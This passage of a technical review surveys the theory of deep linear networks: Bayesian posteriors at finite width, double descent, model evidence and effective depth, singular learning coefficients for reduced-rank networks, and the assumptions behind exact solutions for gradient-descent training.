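This is positive only if σ²(1 − α) is below 1. In that case the test error converges as layers are added, falling towards its limit if V is below 1 (the value with no hidden layers) and rising towards it if V is above 1. If σ²(1 − α) exceeds 1, u approaches σ²(1 − α) and the variance grows exponentially with depth. For networks with no more hidden units per layer than examples, σ²(1 − α) is always below 1.

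Ordinary settings can be close to the boundary. In two simulations with 100 clustered examples and σ = 1.35, σ²(1 − α) was 0.91 for layers of 200 units and 1.09 for layers of 250. As depth increased, the test error levelled off in the narrower network and diverged in the wider one. With σ = 1.1, a weaker teacher and 200 units per layer, adding layers lowered the test error.

### As many examples as input dimensions

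When the number of examples approaches N0, the minimum-norm interpolant must become very long to fit noisy labels. For random Gaussian inputs, r grows as 1/(1 − α0). The equation for u reduces to u^(L+1) ≈ ασ²r, so u^L grows as (1 − α0)^(−L/(L+1)). The unseen part of a test input shrinks in proportion to 1 − α0. The variance is the product of these two factors, so it vanishes as (1 − α0)^(1/(L+1)). The main text of Li and Sompolinsky's paper has 1/L as the exponent, but their appendix and the equation for u give 1/(L + 1). Hidden layers slow the decline. Going from α0 = 0.9 to 0.99 divides the variance by 10 without hidden layers, but only by about 3 with one.

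The squared bias diverges as 1/(1 − α0) and dominates the error. With more than N0 examples, the training data span every input direction, so the variance is zero and a deep network at zero temperature makes the same predictions as linear regression.

The test error therefore peaks at P = N0, as in fully trained linear regression. The fall, rise and second fall around this peak are known as double descent. The lowest error can lie on either side of the peak, depending on the task. In simulations with 500 input dimensions and a linear teacher, it lay beyond the peak. When each cluster instead had a random label of 1 or −1, it lay before the peak, because no linear map can fit more than N0 such labels. A temperature above zero removes the divergence at the peak. For the random labels, the best temperature was zero when α0 was 0.1 or 0.25 and positive when α0 was 0.75 or more.

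Changing the number of hidden units never produces such a peak in this model, since the error only rises or only falls with N.

### What the hidden layers learn

It would be easy to conclude from a single rescaling factor that the hidden layers learn nothing but a scale. Li and Sompolinsky also calculated the average kernel of the hidden layers under the posterior. With one hidden layer it is

σ²(1 − 1/N)K0 + (σ²/(Nu)) yyᵀ.

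The second term makes examples with the same label more similar. Each of its entries is only of order 1/N, but they add up along the direction y. For labels of 1 and −1, the matrix yyᵀ/N has an eigenvalue of α, which does not shrink as the network grows.

*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, Pacelli and colleagues, 2025) measures this change by the distance between the average hidden activations of two classes. For equally large classes, an exact fit adds 4/u to the squared distance, because the outputs for the two classes differ by 2 and a readout of length √u can produce this difference only if the averages are at least 2/√u apart. With α = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the addition is 2.4 for r = 4 and 5.9 for r = 0.25. The corresponding distance under the prior grows in proportion to N/P, so the addition is negligible by comparison in an infinitely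 wide network.

Corti and colleagues conclude that one should not look for feature learning in the predictions of fully connected networks, because the mean prediction has the same form as at infinite width. They are clearly right for linear networks at zero temperature.

### Trained against random hidden layers

Even so, training the hidden layers could lower the test error of a posterior sample compared with leaving them random. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) compared the two cases in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*. In a random feature model, the hidden weights stay fixed at one random draw, and only the readout has a posterior. Their inputs had independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, and the true θ had length 1.

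For a network with all layers trained and fewer examples than input dimensions, the error of a posterior sample is

(1 − α0) + ν²α0/(1 − α0) + (1 − α0)σ²u^L.

The first two terms are the squared bias and the third is the variance. For random features with more hidden units per layer than examples, it is

(1 − α0)(1 + σ^(2L+2)(1 − α)^L + Lα/(1 − α)) + ν²(α0/(1 − α0) + Lα/(1 − α)).

The terms with 1 − α in the denominator come from the randomness of the features. They diverge as N approaches P, where there are barely enough features to fit the labels and the readout weights grow very large. With fewer features, the model cannot fit the labels exactly, and the error falls again. The next table shows this for 500 noiseless examples in 1,000 dimensions, with one hidden layer and σ² = 1.

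| Hidden units | Random features | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 450 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| 550 | 5.55 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Random features therefore show double descent in the number of hidden units, even without label noise. The trained network avoids this because it can change its hidden weights when there are too few units. Its error is the same in every row because r = σ² = 1 here.

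Random features can have the lowest error at an intermediate width, whereas trained networks always do best at one of the two extremes of width. With noiseless labels and σ² above 1, the best width for random features is N = Pσ²/(σ² − 1). For σ² = 2, one hidden layer and α0 = 0.5, this is twice as many units as examples, and the error is 2.0, compared with 2.5 at infinite width. A trained network of the same width has an error of 1.87, which falls towards 1 as the network narrows.

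The comparison also bears on a common way of studying feature learning, which is to calculate the first correction to the infinite-width limit. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that the corrections of order α are identical for random and trained features. The gap between the two errors is

(1 − α0 + ν²) × L(L + 1)α² / (2s),

up to terms of order α³, where s is σ^(2L+2) divided by 1 + ν²/(1 − α0). In the example with 5,000 hidden units, this comes to 0.005 on an error of about 1. A wide network that beats its infinite-width limit has therefore not shown that its learned features are responsible, because random features of the same width would do almost equally well.

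These formulas rely on the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. However, for trained networks with equal layers, the result agrees with Li and Sompolinsky's equation, which they derived differently. Numerical calculations with 100 input dimensions also agreed well with both sets of formulas.

How strongly the result supports learned features depends on the comparison. Trained hidden layers do better than random ones, but in a linear task random hidden layers can only lose or distort what the inputs already contain. Linear regression without hidden layers has the same posterior mean as the trained network, so the hidden layers do not improve predictions averaged over the posterior. Bhandarkar and Hanin's one-step features likewise brought no improvement on isotropic inputs.

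### Several outputs

With m outputs, the product of the upper layers is a matrix V with m rows instead of the vector v. The number |v|² becomes the m × m matrix VVᵀ, which describes how strongly the outputs vary and how they vary together. Li and Sompolinsky's factor u becomes an m × m matrix U, and r becomes the matrix R = YᵀK0⁻¹Y/P, where Y holds the labels, one column per output. U and R have the same eigenvectors, and each pair of corresponding eigenvalues satisfies the single-output equation, so the problem splits into m independent combinations of outputs. Unlike Saxe and colleagues' modes, these combinations require neither whitened inputs nor aligned weights.

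Suppose there are two outputs, and that R has eigenvalue 4 for their sum and 0.25 for their difference. With σ² = 1, L = 1 and α = 0.5, the eigenvalues of U are again 1.69 and 0.68. In the basis of the two outputs, U has 1.18 on the diagonal and 0.50 off it. The two outputs therefore have a correlation of 0.42 under the posterior, whereas at infinite width they would be independent.

The mean is still the minimum-norm interpolant if every training input has a complete set of labels. But the simple rule for width no longer holds for a single output. If the eigenvalues of R are 2.1 and 0.1 for the same two combinations, the variance factor of each output is 1 at infinite width, 0.95 at α = 0.5 and close to 1.1 in very narrow networks, so the best width is now between the two extremes.

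Having several outputs also makes the change in the hidden layers less uniform. The learned part of the hidden kernel is proportional to yyᵀ when there is one output, but with several it gives more weight to combinations of outputs with a small eigenvalue of R, which are easy to fit from the inputs. Li and Sompolinsky trained a linear network with three hidden layers on images of the digits 1, 5, 6 and 7. Four outputs identified the digit and two identified its pair (1 and 7, or 5 and 6). Differences between single digits stood out more in the learned part of the hidden kernels than in the labels. These differences weakened from layer to layer, while the learned part as a whole grew.

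### Exact mixtures and convolutions

Li and Sompolinsky's derivation relies on the peak of an integral in the limit of large networks. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) explains that later work made the derivation rigorous with exact formulas for finite N and P. Hanin and Zlokapa's formulas covered networks with one output. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) extended the exact formulas to several outputs and to convolutional networks.

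They proved that the outputs of a finite linear network are a mixture of Gaussians. For a network with m outputs and L hidden layers of width N, one can sample the outputs by drawing a random m × m Wishart matrix for each hidden layer, combining the L matrices into one, and drawing from a Gaussian whose covariance is the input kernel multiplied by that matrix. Each Wishart matrix is the average of N products zzᵀ, where each z is an independent Gaussian vector with m entries. The width enters only as the number of terms in this average. For a network with two outputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units, three 2 × 2 matrices replace more than two million weights. The theorem requires more hidden units per layer than outputs.

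With a squared-error loss, the posterior is again a mixture of Gaussians, in which the labels change the probability of each set of matrices. If N and P are large and one set dominates, its equations are exactly those of Li and Sompolinsky. Bassetti and colleagues give good reasons to expect this but do not prove it for arbitrary data, because the argument also requires the label term in the formula to grow in proportion to P.

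Convolutional networks depart furthest from a single rescaling. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position of the input, for example at every place in an image, and each layer has many such filters, called channels. In the linear networks that Bassetti and colleagues study, with one channel at the input, the kernel has the form

K(x, x′) ∝ Σ T_ij x_i x′_j,

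where i and j run over positions. With infinitely many channels, T is the identity matrix, so the kernel compares each position only with the same position in the other input. With finitely many, T is random, and its posterior depends on the data. The network can then give some pairs of positions more weight than others. This changes the shape of the kernel as well as its size, and the factor no longer cancels from the mean prediction.

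In the running example, we can treat the two coordinates as two positions, with each filter covering both. If T is the identity, the kernel prediction is the minimum-norm interpolant (1, 2). If T instead has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, which favours maps with similar values at both positions, the exact fit becomes about (1.43, 1.79), and the prediction for the input (2, −1) rises from 0 to 1.07. The number of channels in a convolutional network can therefore affect the posterior mean even at zero temperature.

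## Depth, model evidence and the limit of many examples

Li and Sompolinsky's equation describes wide networks with a fixed number of hidden layers. It does not cover networks whose depth grows with their width, which Hanin and Zlokapa treat in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* for one output and an exact fit. It also does not cover a network of fixed size as the number of training examples grows. That case belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function.

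Both rely on the model evidence, the probability a model assigns to the training labels after averaging over its prior. Statisticians use it to compare models that all fit the data.

### One variable in place of all the weights

We again write the network as f(x) = v·W(1)x, where v is the product of all the matrices above the first. Under the prior, each hidden layer multiplies |v|² by σ² times the average of N squared standard Gaussians, which follows a gamma distribution. The L averages are independent. Given |v|², the part of θ in the P seen directions has P independent Gaussian coordinates. The squared length of this part is therefore a product of L + 1 gamma variables, one for each hidden layer and one for the training inputs.

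The evidence is the density of this product at |θ̂|², the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolant, multiplied by factors that do not depend on depth or width. The density of a product of gamma variables is not elementary in general. It is a Meijer-G function, which is defined by an integral over one complex variable. Exponentials and Bessel functions are special cases. A network with 1,000 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units has 120,100 weights, and the Meijer-G function reduces the integral over all of them to an integral over one variable. The posterior average of |v|², which sets the variance of the predictions, is a ratio of two such functions. These formulas hold for any depth and widths, and for any training set with at most N0 linearly independent inputs.

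In the running example the integral is elementary. Take the training input (1, 2), σ² = 1 and one hidden layer of two units. Without the hidden layer, the prior for the label y is Gaussian with variance 2.5. With it, the prior becomes a two-sided exponential distribution with the same variance and heavier tails:

density of y = exp(−2|y|/√5) / √5.

When the label is 5, the hidden layer triples the model evidence, from 0.0017 to 0.0051. When the label is 1, which is not unusual under either prior, the hidden layer lowers the evidence from 0.207 to 0.183.

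### How the labels affect unseen directions

Without a hidden layer, the labels carry no information about the unseen part of θ. A hidden layer makes the seen and unseen parts dependent, because the same factor |v| multiplies both. If fitting the labels requires a long θ̂, then |v| was probably large, so the unseen part is probably long too.

In the example, the posterior average of |v|² is |y|/√5 + ½, while the prior average is 1. The posterior average is 2.74 for the label 5, as given earlier, and 0.54 for the label 0.1.

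The labels affect only the length of the unseen part. Its direction stays uniformly random because neither the prior nor the labels favour any unseen direction. When there are many unseen directions, each coordinate of a random direction is nearly Gaussian, and so is the prediction for any new input. The mean and a single variance then describe the prediction almost completely.

### Effective depth

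For large networks, Hanin and Zlokapa express this variance through a number ν, which from here on replaces the earlier use of the letter for label noise:

ν = |θ̂|²/α0.

If the labels are noiseless and the inputs vary equally in all directions, ν is the natural estimate of the squared length of the true θ, because the squared length of θ̂ is on average a fraction α0 of that value.

At fixed depth, with N and P growing in proportion, their equation is

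ν/σ^(2L+2) = (1 + z/α)(1 + z)^L.

This is the layer-by-layer equation in other variables. Setting u = σ²(1 + z) turns 1 − u/σ² into −z. Since r = ν/σ², the ratio r/u^L equals ν/(σ^(2L+2)(1 + z)^L), which is 1 + z/α by the equation above. The right-hand side α(1 − r/u^L) is therefore also −z. The agreement is useful because the two derivations have little in common, with one removing the layers in sequence and the other expanding an exact formula.

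The exact formula also allows L to grow. Let σ² = 1, and let L and P both be large but small compared with N. The posterior then depends on the architecture only through the effective depth,

λ = LP/N.

To see this, put z = αt in the fixed-depth equation. As α becomes small while αL = λ stays fixed, (1 + αt)^L approaches e^(λt), which leaves

ν = (1 + t)e^(λt).

The variance of a prediction is S|x⊥|²/N0, where S = ν/(1 + t) is the variance scale. The table gives S for two values of ν. For 100 examples, it also shows how far the natural logarithm of the evidence falls below its maximum, counting only the terms proportional to P.

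| λ | S for ν = 4 | Shortfall in log-evidence | S for ν = 0.25 | Shortfall in log-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80.7 | 1 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 26.6 | 0.57 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 4.4 | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| Limit | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

With 100 examples and layers of 1,000 units, λ = 1 corresponds to ten hidden layers and λ = 10 to a hundred. The approximation is already good at ten layers, where it gives 2.22 and the fixed-depth equation gives 2.20.

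The quantity λ = LP/N is the ratio of two variances of the logarithm of |v|². Under the prior, the variance is about 2L/N, because each hidden layer contributes 2/N. The training data determine the logarithm with a variance of about 2/P, because they reveal P random coordinates of θ. When λ is small, the prior constrains |v|² more tightly than the data do, and S stays near 1. When λ is large, the data constrain it more tightly, and S approaches ν. Adding layers therefore has the same effect on S as adding examples, but only adding examples reduces the number of unseen directions.

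Hanin and Zlokapa also interpret λ heuristically in terms of rank. A product of L random N × N matrices has only about N/L non-negligible singular values, so λ is the number of examples divided by this effective rank.

### Why deeper networks have higher evidence

With σ² = 1 and λ = 0, the prior puts almost all its probability near |v|² = 1, so |θ̂|² is expected to be close to α0. If ν is 4, fitting the labels requires a squared length four times as large. A single Gaussian coordinate could easily be twice its expected size, but 100 independent coordinates are almost never twice their expected size on average. This mismatch lowers the evidence for the network without hidden layers by a factor of about 10³⁵ in the table. Depth spreads the prior for |v|² over a wide range, so values such as 4 or 0.25 are less improbable.

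The leading term of the log-evidence grows with λ at the rate Pt²/4, which is positive unless t is zero. If ν is exactly 1, t is zero at every depth and this gain disappears. The next term in the expansion then makes depth a disadvantage, dividing the evidence by about √(1 + λ), or 3.3 at λ = 10, because a spread-out prior puts probability on values of |v|² that the data rule out. The same effect appeared in the small example with label 1.

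The paper's statement that evidence is highest at infinite depth therefore needs some care. It refers to networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width, not to adding layers without end at a fixed width. When L/N stays fixed, the logarithm of |v|² is Gaussian under the prior, with mean −L/N and variance 2L/N, and the evidence is highest at

L/N = √(1 + (ln ν)²) − 1.

For both ν = 4 and ν = 0.25, this is about 0.71. The maximum is very flat. For ν = 4, the evidence at L = 2N is only about a third lower than at the maximum. The posterior also hardly changes with depth in this range, because S equals ν for any fixed positive L/N. A network that is much too shallow has exponentially lower evidence.

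The preference for depth also depends on setting σ² = 1. At a fixed depth, the evidence is highest when σ² = ν^(1/(L+1)). For ν = 4, the best σ² is 4 with no hidden layers, 2 with one, 1.15 with nine and 1.01 with ninety-nine. The best σ² approaches 1 for any ν as layers are added, so σ² = 1 is the natural choice for a deep network when nothing is known about the data. With σ² = 1.1 and ν = 4, the evidence peaks at 13 or 14 hidden layers and falls beyond that.

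When σ² is set to its best value, the posterior variance scale is ν at every depth, even with no hidden layers. Linear regression with a well-chosen prior variance therefore makes the same predictions as the very deep network. Hanin and Zlokapa present this equivalence as a principled reason to prefer deep networks when the prior cannot depend on the data. This advantage is real but narrow, because depth only removes the need to estimate a single number, which a statistician could estimate directly from |θ̂|².

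### Higher evidence can mean higher test error

When S = ν, the unseen part of θ has squared length |θ̂|²(1 − α0)/α0, so the average squared coordinate is the same in unseen directions as in seen ones. Hanin and Zlokapa call this optimal extrapolation, meaning that it maximises the evidence, which is not the same as minimising the test error.

Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, α0 is 0.5, and noiseless labels come from a true θ of squared length 4. Then ν is close to 4. The posterior mean misses half of the true squared length, so its test error is 2 at every depth. A posterior sample has an additional variance of S/2, which makes its error 2.5 at λ = 0 and 3.8 at λ = 10. As λ grows further, the error approaches 4, and the evidence increases greatly. If the true squared length is 0.25 instead, the evidence still increases with λ, but the error of a sample falls from 0.63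 to 0.25.

At optimal extrapolation, the variance of a posterior sample equals the squared error of the posterior mean. A sample's expected squared error is therefore exactly twice that of the mean, whatever the true squared length.

The posterior's uncertainty matches the error of the posterior mean more closely as depth increases. For ν = 4 and λ = 0, the posterior variance is 0.5 but the mean has a squared error of 2, so the posterior is overconfident. In the limit of large λ, both are 2. This closer match is also why the evidence rises. The evidence is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. It is therefore high when the model assigns high probability to each new label, but an overconfident model often assigns new labels very low probability. In the example, the average negative log-probability of a new label falls from 2.57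 to 1.77 as λ grows, although the squared error of a posterior sample rises.

The match depends on unseen directions resembling seen ones. If the true map lies entirely in the seen directions, the minimum-norm interpolant is exact, but the deep posterior still gives the unseen directions the same average squared coordinate as the seen ones. This is nearly the case when inputs vary mostly along a few relevant directions, which are the inputs that suit the minimum-norm interpolant best.

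### The learning coefficient

With more examples than input dimensions, no input direction is unseen, and the remaining error comes from noise in the labels. Suppose the labels come from a fixed linear map plus Gaussian noise, and set the temperature T to the noise variance. As the number of examples P grows with the network held fixed, the posterior concentrates on the weights that compute the true map. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how quickly the predictions improve.

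The theory defines generalisation error through probabilities. It compares the log-probability of a new label under the true distribution with its log-probability under the posterior-averaged prediction, and averages the difference. This expected error falls as

Λ/P.

The number Λ is the learning coefficient, usually written λ in the literature. The capital letter distinguishes it from the effective depth. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and whitened inputs, the squared error of the averaged prediction, summed over the outputs, is about 2Λ/P.

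The evidence links Λ to prediction. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) sets out that, apart from smaller terms, the average log-evidence is Λ ln P lower than the log-probability of the labels under the true map. The evidence is the product of the probabilities given to each label when it is predicted from the earlier examples, so this gap is the accumulated error of those predictions. Predicting one more example adds Λ(ln(P + 1) − ln P) to the gap, which is about Λ/P.

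Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain Λ geometrically, through the volume of weights whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls in proportion to ε^Λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. P examples can rule out weights whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/P, so roughly P^(−Λ) of the prior remains. A smaller Λ means that more of the prior already had near-minimal loss.

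In an ordinary model with d parameters and a single best setting, the loss is quadratic near the minimum and Λ is d/2. The network with two weights a and b does not follow this rule. If the true map is zero, the loss is ½(ab)², which is zero along both axes. When a and b range between −1 and 1, |ab| is below 0.01 for 5.6 per cent of weight pairs. For a single weight w in the same range, |w| is below 0.01 for only 1 per cent of values. The volume of weight pairs with loss below ε shrinks as √ε times a logarithm, so Λ is ½, whereas the d/2 rule would give 1. Counting weights overstates the model's complexity because changing a has hardly any effect when b is near zero.

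### The formula for one hidden layer

Statisticians know a linear network with one hidden layer and several outputs as reduced-rank regression, because the hidden layer limits the rank of the end-to-end map. In 2005, Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficient for all sizes. Let m be the number of outputs and k the rank of the true map, which the network must be wide enough to represent. The main case is

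Λ = N0m/2 − (N0 + m − N − k)²/8,

plus 1/8 if N0 + m + N + k is odd. It applies when N0 + k ≤ m + N, m + k ≤ N0 + N and N + k ≤ N0 + m. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list the remaining cases:

- If N0 + k exceeds m + N, then Λ = (Nm − Nk + N0k)/2.
- If m + k exceeds N0 + N, then Λ = (N0N − Nk + mk)/2.
- If N + k exceeds N0 + m, then Λ = N0m/2.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, tabulate the coefficient for three inputs and five outputs. With three hidden units and a true map of rank zero, the formula gives 7.5 − 25/8 + 1/8 = 4.5. Half the network's 24 weights would be 12. Half the number of entries in the end-to-end map is 7.5, which is the coefficient for linear regression without a hidden layer. With noise of variance 1 and 1,000 examples, the squared error is therefore about 0.009 with the hidden layer and 0.015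 without it. Both models can represent the same maps. The difference comes from the prior, which places more probability near low-rank maps when it applies to two factors instead of their product.

A preference for low rank does not require gradient descent, because the posterior also has this preference and involves no training path. This answer is only partial. The learning coefficient describes how fast the posterior removes noise when the data determine the map, and we cannot infer from it which map the posterior favours when several fit equally well, as in matrix completion.

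Experiments agree with the formula at moderate sizes. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) reports coefficients estimated by sampling for networks with six inputs, six outputs and a true map of rank three. For three, four, five and six hidden units, the theory gives 13.5, 15, 16 and 17, and the average estimates were 13.44, 14.69, 15.74 and 16.53. The estimates are lower because of terms smaller than ln P, which matter more in the larger networks. Each unneeded hidden unit adds 12 weights but only 1 or 1.5 to the coefficient, so excess width does little harm.

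The coefficient also matters for choosing the rank of a model. The standard Bayesian information criterion approximates the log-evidence by subtracting half the model's dimension times ln P from the best log-likelihood. In the example with three inputs, five outputs and true rank zero, it subtracts 7.5 ln P, while the correct penalty is 4.5 ln P. The difference is about 21 at 1,000 examples. According to Drton and Plummer, this excess explains why, in simulations, the criterion tends to select ranks that are too small. The correct penalty depends on the true rank, which is what the statistician is trying to find. Drton and Plummer therefore average the penalties for all possible true ranks, with weights that depend on the data.

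### What more layers change

Aoyagi also gives a formula for any number of hidden layers, which extends her 2024 solution to networks with a constant term in each layer. Without constant terms, it starts by subtracting the true rank k from the width of every layer, including the input and output. If one of these excess widths is zero, Λ is k(N0 + m − k)/2. Otherwise, choose the smallest excess widths, ℓ + 1 of them, so that their sum A is at least ℓ times each chosen one and less than ℓ times each of the others. With B the sum of their squares and a the remainder when A is divided by ℓ,

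Λ = k(N0 + m − k)/2 + (A² + a(ℓ − a))/(4ℓ) − B/4.

For three inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, five outputs and rank zero, the chosen widths are 3, 3 and 3. These give ℓ = 2, A = 9, B = 27 and a = 1, so Λ = 82/8 − 27/4 = 3.5. The following table applies the formula to networks with the same numbers of inputs and outputs and three units in every hidden layer.

| True rank | No hidden layers | One | Two | Three |
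|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Half the number of weights | 7.5 | 12 | 16.5 | 21 |

Adding layers increases the number of weights but never increases the coefficient here. It lowers the coefficient only when the true map has low rank, and the coefficient soon stops falling. A fourth hidden layer would leave every entry unchanged. Including constant terms in each layer would raise every entry by 2.5, which is half the number of outputs.

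For a network with one output, a non-zero true map has rank one, so the excess width of the output is zero and Λ is N0/2 at every depth and width. Hidden layers therefore bring no gain in this limit, just as they left the posterior mean unchanged at zero temperature. Λ also does not depend on the prior variance σ², because it is the same for any smooth prior that is positive at the best weights. The scale of the weights, which determined the variance when examples were scarce, now affects only terms that grow more slowly than ln P.

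Exact learning coefficients are known for few models, so Lau and colleagues used Aoyagi's formula to test a method for estimating them in any kind of network. Their method starts from trained weights and samples nearby weights with noisy gradient steps at a temperature that grows as ln P. It then divides the average increase in total training loss by ln P. In deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates closely matched the theoretical values, even when sampling started from a minimum found by stochastic gradient descent.

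## Which assumptions each treatment needs

Li and Sompolinsky proposed the posterior as a way around the restrictions of the exact training solutions, arguing that their results rely on equilibrium but not on special data or particular initial weights. They are right about the data, as long as the question concerns predictions for given inputs. The gain on initial weights is smaller than it seems, because equilibrium already means that the network has trained long enough for its initial weights not to matter. Papers since 2020 have also narrowed the contrast by solving training under weaker conditions.

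### What the 2013 solution needs

Saxe and colleagues assumed whitened inputs, a squared loss, a very small learning rate, gradients computed on the whole training set, and initial weights that line up with the modes and have equal size in both layers. Of these assumptions, whitening matters most, and an example with two modes is enough to show why.

As an example, a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and Σyx is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. At the start, hidden unit 1 connects only input 1 to output 1, and hidden unit 2 connects only input 2 to output 2. The end-to-end map is then diagonal, with small entries u₁ and u₂. If the inputs are whitened, the map stays diagonal, and u₁ and u₂ rise along separate sigmoid curves to 2 and 1.

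Now suppose that the inputs are correlated, so that Σxx has 1 on the diagonal and ½ off it. The gradient for each layer contains the matrix Σyx − W(2)W(1)Σxx, whose rows are now

(2 − u₁, −u₁/2) and (−u₂/2, 1 − u₂).

The off-diagonal entries would be zero with whitened inputs, but here mode 1 creates an error between input 2 and output 1 as soon as it grows. Gradient descent corrects the error by giving hidden unit 1 a negative weight from input 2, which destroys the alignment. Training ends at the map with rows (2.67, −1.33) and (−0.67, 1.33), whose singular values are 3.23 and 0.83. The 2013 formula is accurate at the beginning, when u₁ and u₂ are tiny and the off-diagonal entries hardly matter, but it gives the wrong final strengths and directions.

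A weaker condition than whitening is enough to keep the modes separate. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) writes the dynamics for inputs whose correlation matrix has the same directions as the modes. If the input variance along a mode is d, the mode follows

du/dt = 2u(s − du)/τ,

which is again a sigmoid, but one that ends at s/d. As *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* points out, the inputs then affect where a mode ends but not how fast it is learned. A mode with s = 2 ends at 2 if d = 1 and at 0.5 if d = 4, and its early growth is the same in both cases. Without a hidden layer it is the other way round, because d sets the speed.

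The 2013 solution's strict whitening also requires at least N0 examples, whereas Li and Sompolinsky's zero-temperature formulas for the posterior require fewer than N0, so in their original forms the two treatments never apply to the same training set. Lampinen and Ganguli narrowed this gap by using perpendicular inputs.

Alignment matters because singular value decompositions do not normally carry over to products of matrices, which Wendin and Altafini treat as the central difficulty. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have singular values 2 and 1. Multiplying the first by itself gives singular values 4 and 1, but multiplying it by the second gives 2 and 2. So unless adjacent layers are aligned, their singular values do not determine those of the end-to-end map. When training starts from small random weights, misalignment causes only the short delay described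 earlier.

The assumption that the layers are equal can determine whether training succeeds. Suppose a network with one unit has learned s = 1 with a = b = 1, and the target then changes to −1. Gradient flow keeps a equal to b, so ab can never become negative, and both weights shrink towards the saddle at zero. If the weights start at 1.1 and 0.9 instead, a² − b² stays at 0.4, so they cannot both reach zero. The smaller weight changes sign, and ab reaches −0.5, half the new target value, at t ≈ 2.0 (with τ = 1). If the weights start at 1.001 and 0.999, ab reaches −0.5 at t ≈ 6.6.

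The gradient of the squared loss is proportional to the error, which is linear in the network's output, so the training data enter only through Σxx and Σyx. Other losses change both the equations and the outcome. For example, with the loss exp(−ab), a simple loss similar to those common in classification, the equation for balanced weights becomes du/dt = 2ue^(−u), and u grows without limit instead of settling at a strength s.

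Finite steps cause a small, controllable error. A step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(s − ab)², so the difference is no longer constant. For s = 1 and u0 = 0.001, it shrinks by about 3 per cent before the mode is half learned if η = 0.01, and by about 0.3 per cent if η = 0.001. But steps larger than 1/s make the balanced solution unstable.

Assuming full-batch training adds little to the assumption of a small learning rate. With small steps, the network sees many examples before its weights change noticeably, so the random differences between batches average out. Both *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) and *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* therefore treat full-batch and stochastic gradient descent as following the same dynamics at small learning rates.

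### Starting from weights that already exist

Dominé, Braun and colleagues removed the need for initial alignment in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2023, first released in 2022). "Prior knowledge" here means the weights left by earlier training, not a Bayesian prior.

They follow three products of the weights instead of the weights themselves: the end-to-end map W(2)W(1), and the matrices W(1)ᵀW(1) and W(2)W(2)ᵀ, which describe the similarities that each layer creates. Arranged as the blocks of one large matrix M, these products obey

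τ dM/dt = FM + MF − M²

if the inputs are whitened and the layers are balanced. F contains Σyx and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type with a known solution, and Fukumizu had applied it to linear networks in 1998. His version needed as many outputs as inputs and was numerically unstable. Dominé and Braun's group removed both problems and tested the result on 50 networks with random sizes and data. The gap between formula and simulation shrank with the learning rate.

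The solution also shows that learning can be fast without being lazy. From large balanced weights, the network learns almost exponentially, without a plateau, yet its hidden layer ends with the same task-related similarities as when it learns slowly from small weights. In the one-unit network, for example, balance means that a² = b² = s at the end of training, whatever the size of the initial weights.

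The inputs must still be whitened and the layers balanced, and the network can have only one hidden layer. The task and the initial map must have full rank. The initial directions must also make a certain matrix invertible, which excludes cases such as the reversal from 1 to −1 with equal weights.

In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé and colleagues relaxed the balance assumption by allowing W(1)W(1)ᵀ − W(2)ᵀW(2) to be any multiple c of the identity. A general imbalance would add terms that do not fit the Riccati equation, but a multiple of the identity can be included in F as an extra diagonal part. As c moves away from zero in either direction, the learning curves of an aligned network's modes change from sigmoids to the nearly exponential curves described earlier. Reversal learning succeeds whenever c is not zero.

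If the layers can start at different scales, lazy training can still involve some task-specific learning. When one layer starts much larger than the other, the kernel barely moves, but the small layer still adapts to the structure of the task. This learning could become useful if someone later rescales the layers.

Their solution still assumes whitened inputs and one hidden layer. It also requires the number of hidden units to equal the number of inputs or the number of outputs, whichever is smaller. A network with one output must therefore have a single hidden unit, so the solution does not cover the wide single-output networks for which the posterior is simplest.

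### Random weights and finite data

Bordelon and Pehlevan removed more of the original assumptions than anyone else, but they did not obtain an explicit formula. Their initial weights are random Gaussian numbers of any scale, the network can have any number of hidden layers, and the training steps have finite size. The inputs vary equally in all directions on average, but a finite sample is not whitened. The labels come from a linear map with optional noise.

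The calculation is exact in the limit where P, N and N0 go to infinity in fixed proportions and the number of training steps stays fixed. In this limit, one typical unit can represent a whole layer. Its value at each step is the sum of a random Gaussian term and a memory term that depends on all earlier steps. The strength of the memory term depends on averages over the units. A computer solves the resulting equations one training step at a time.

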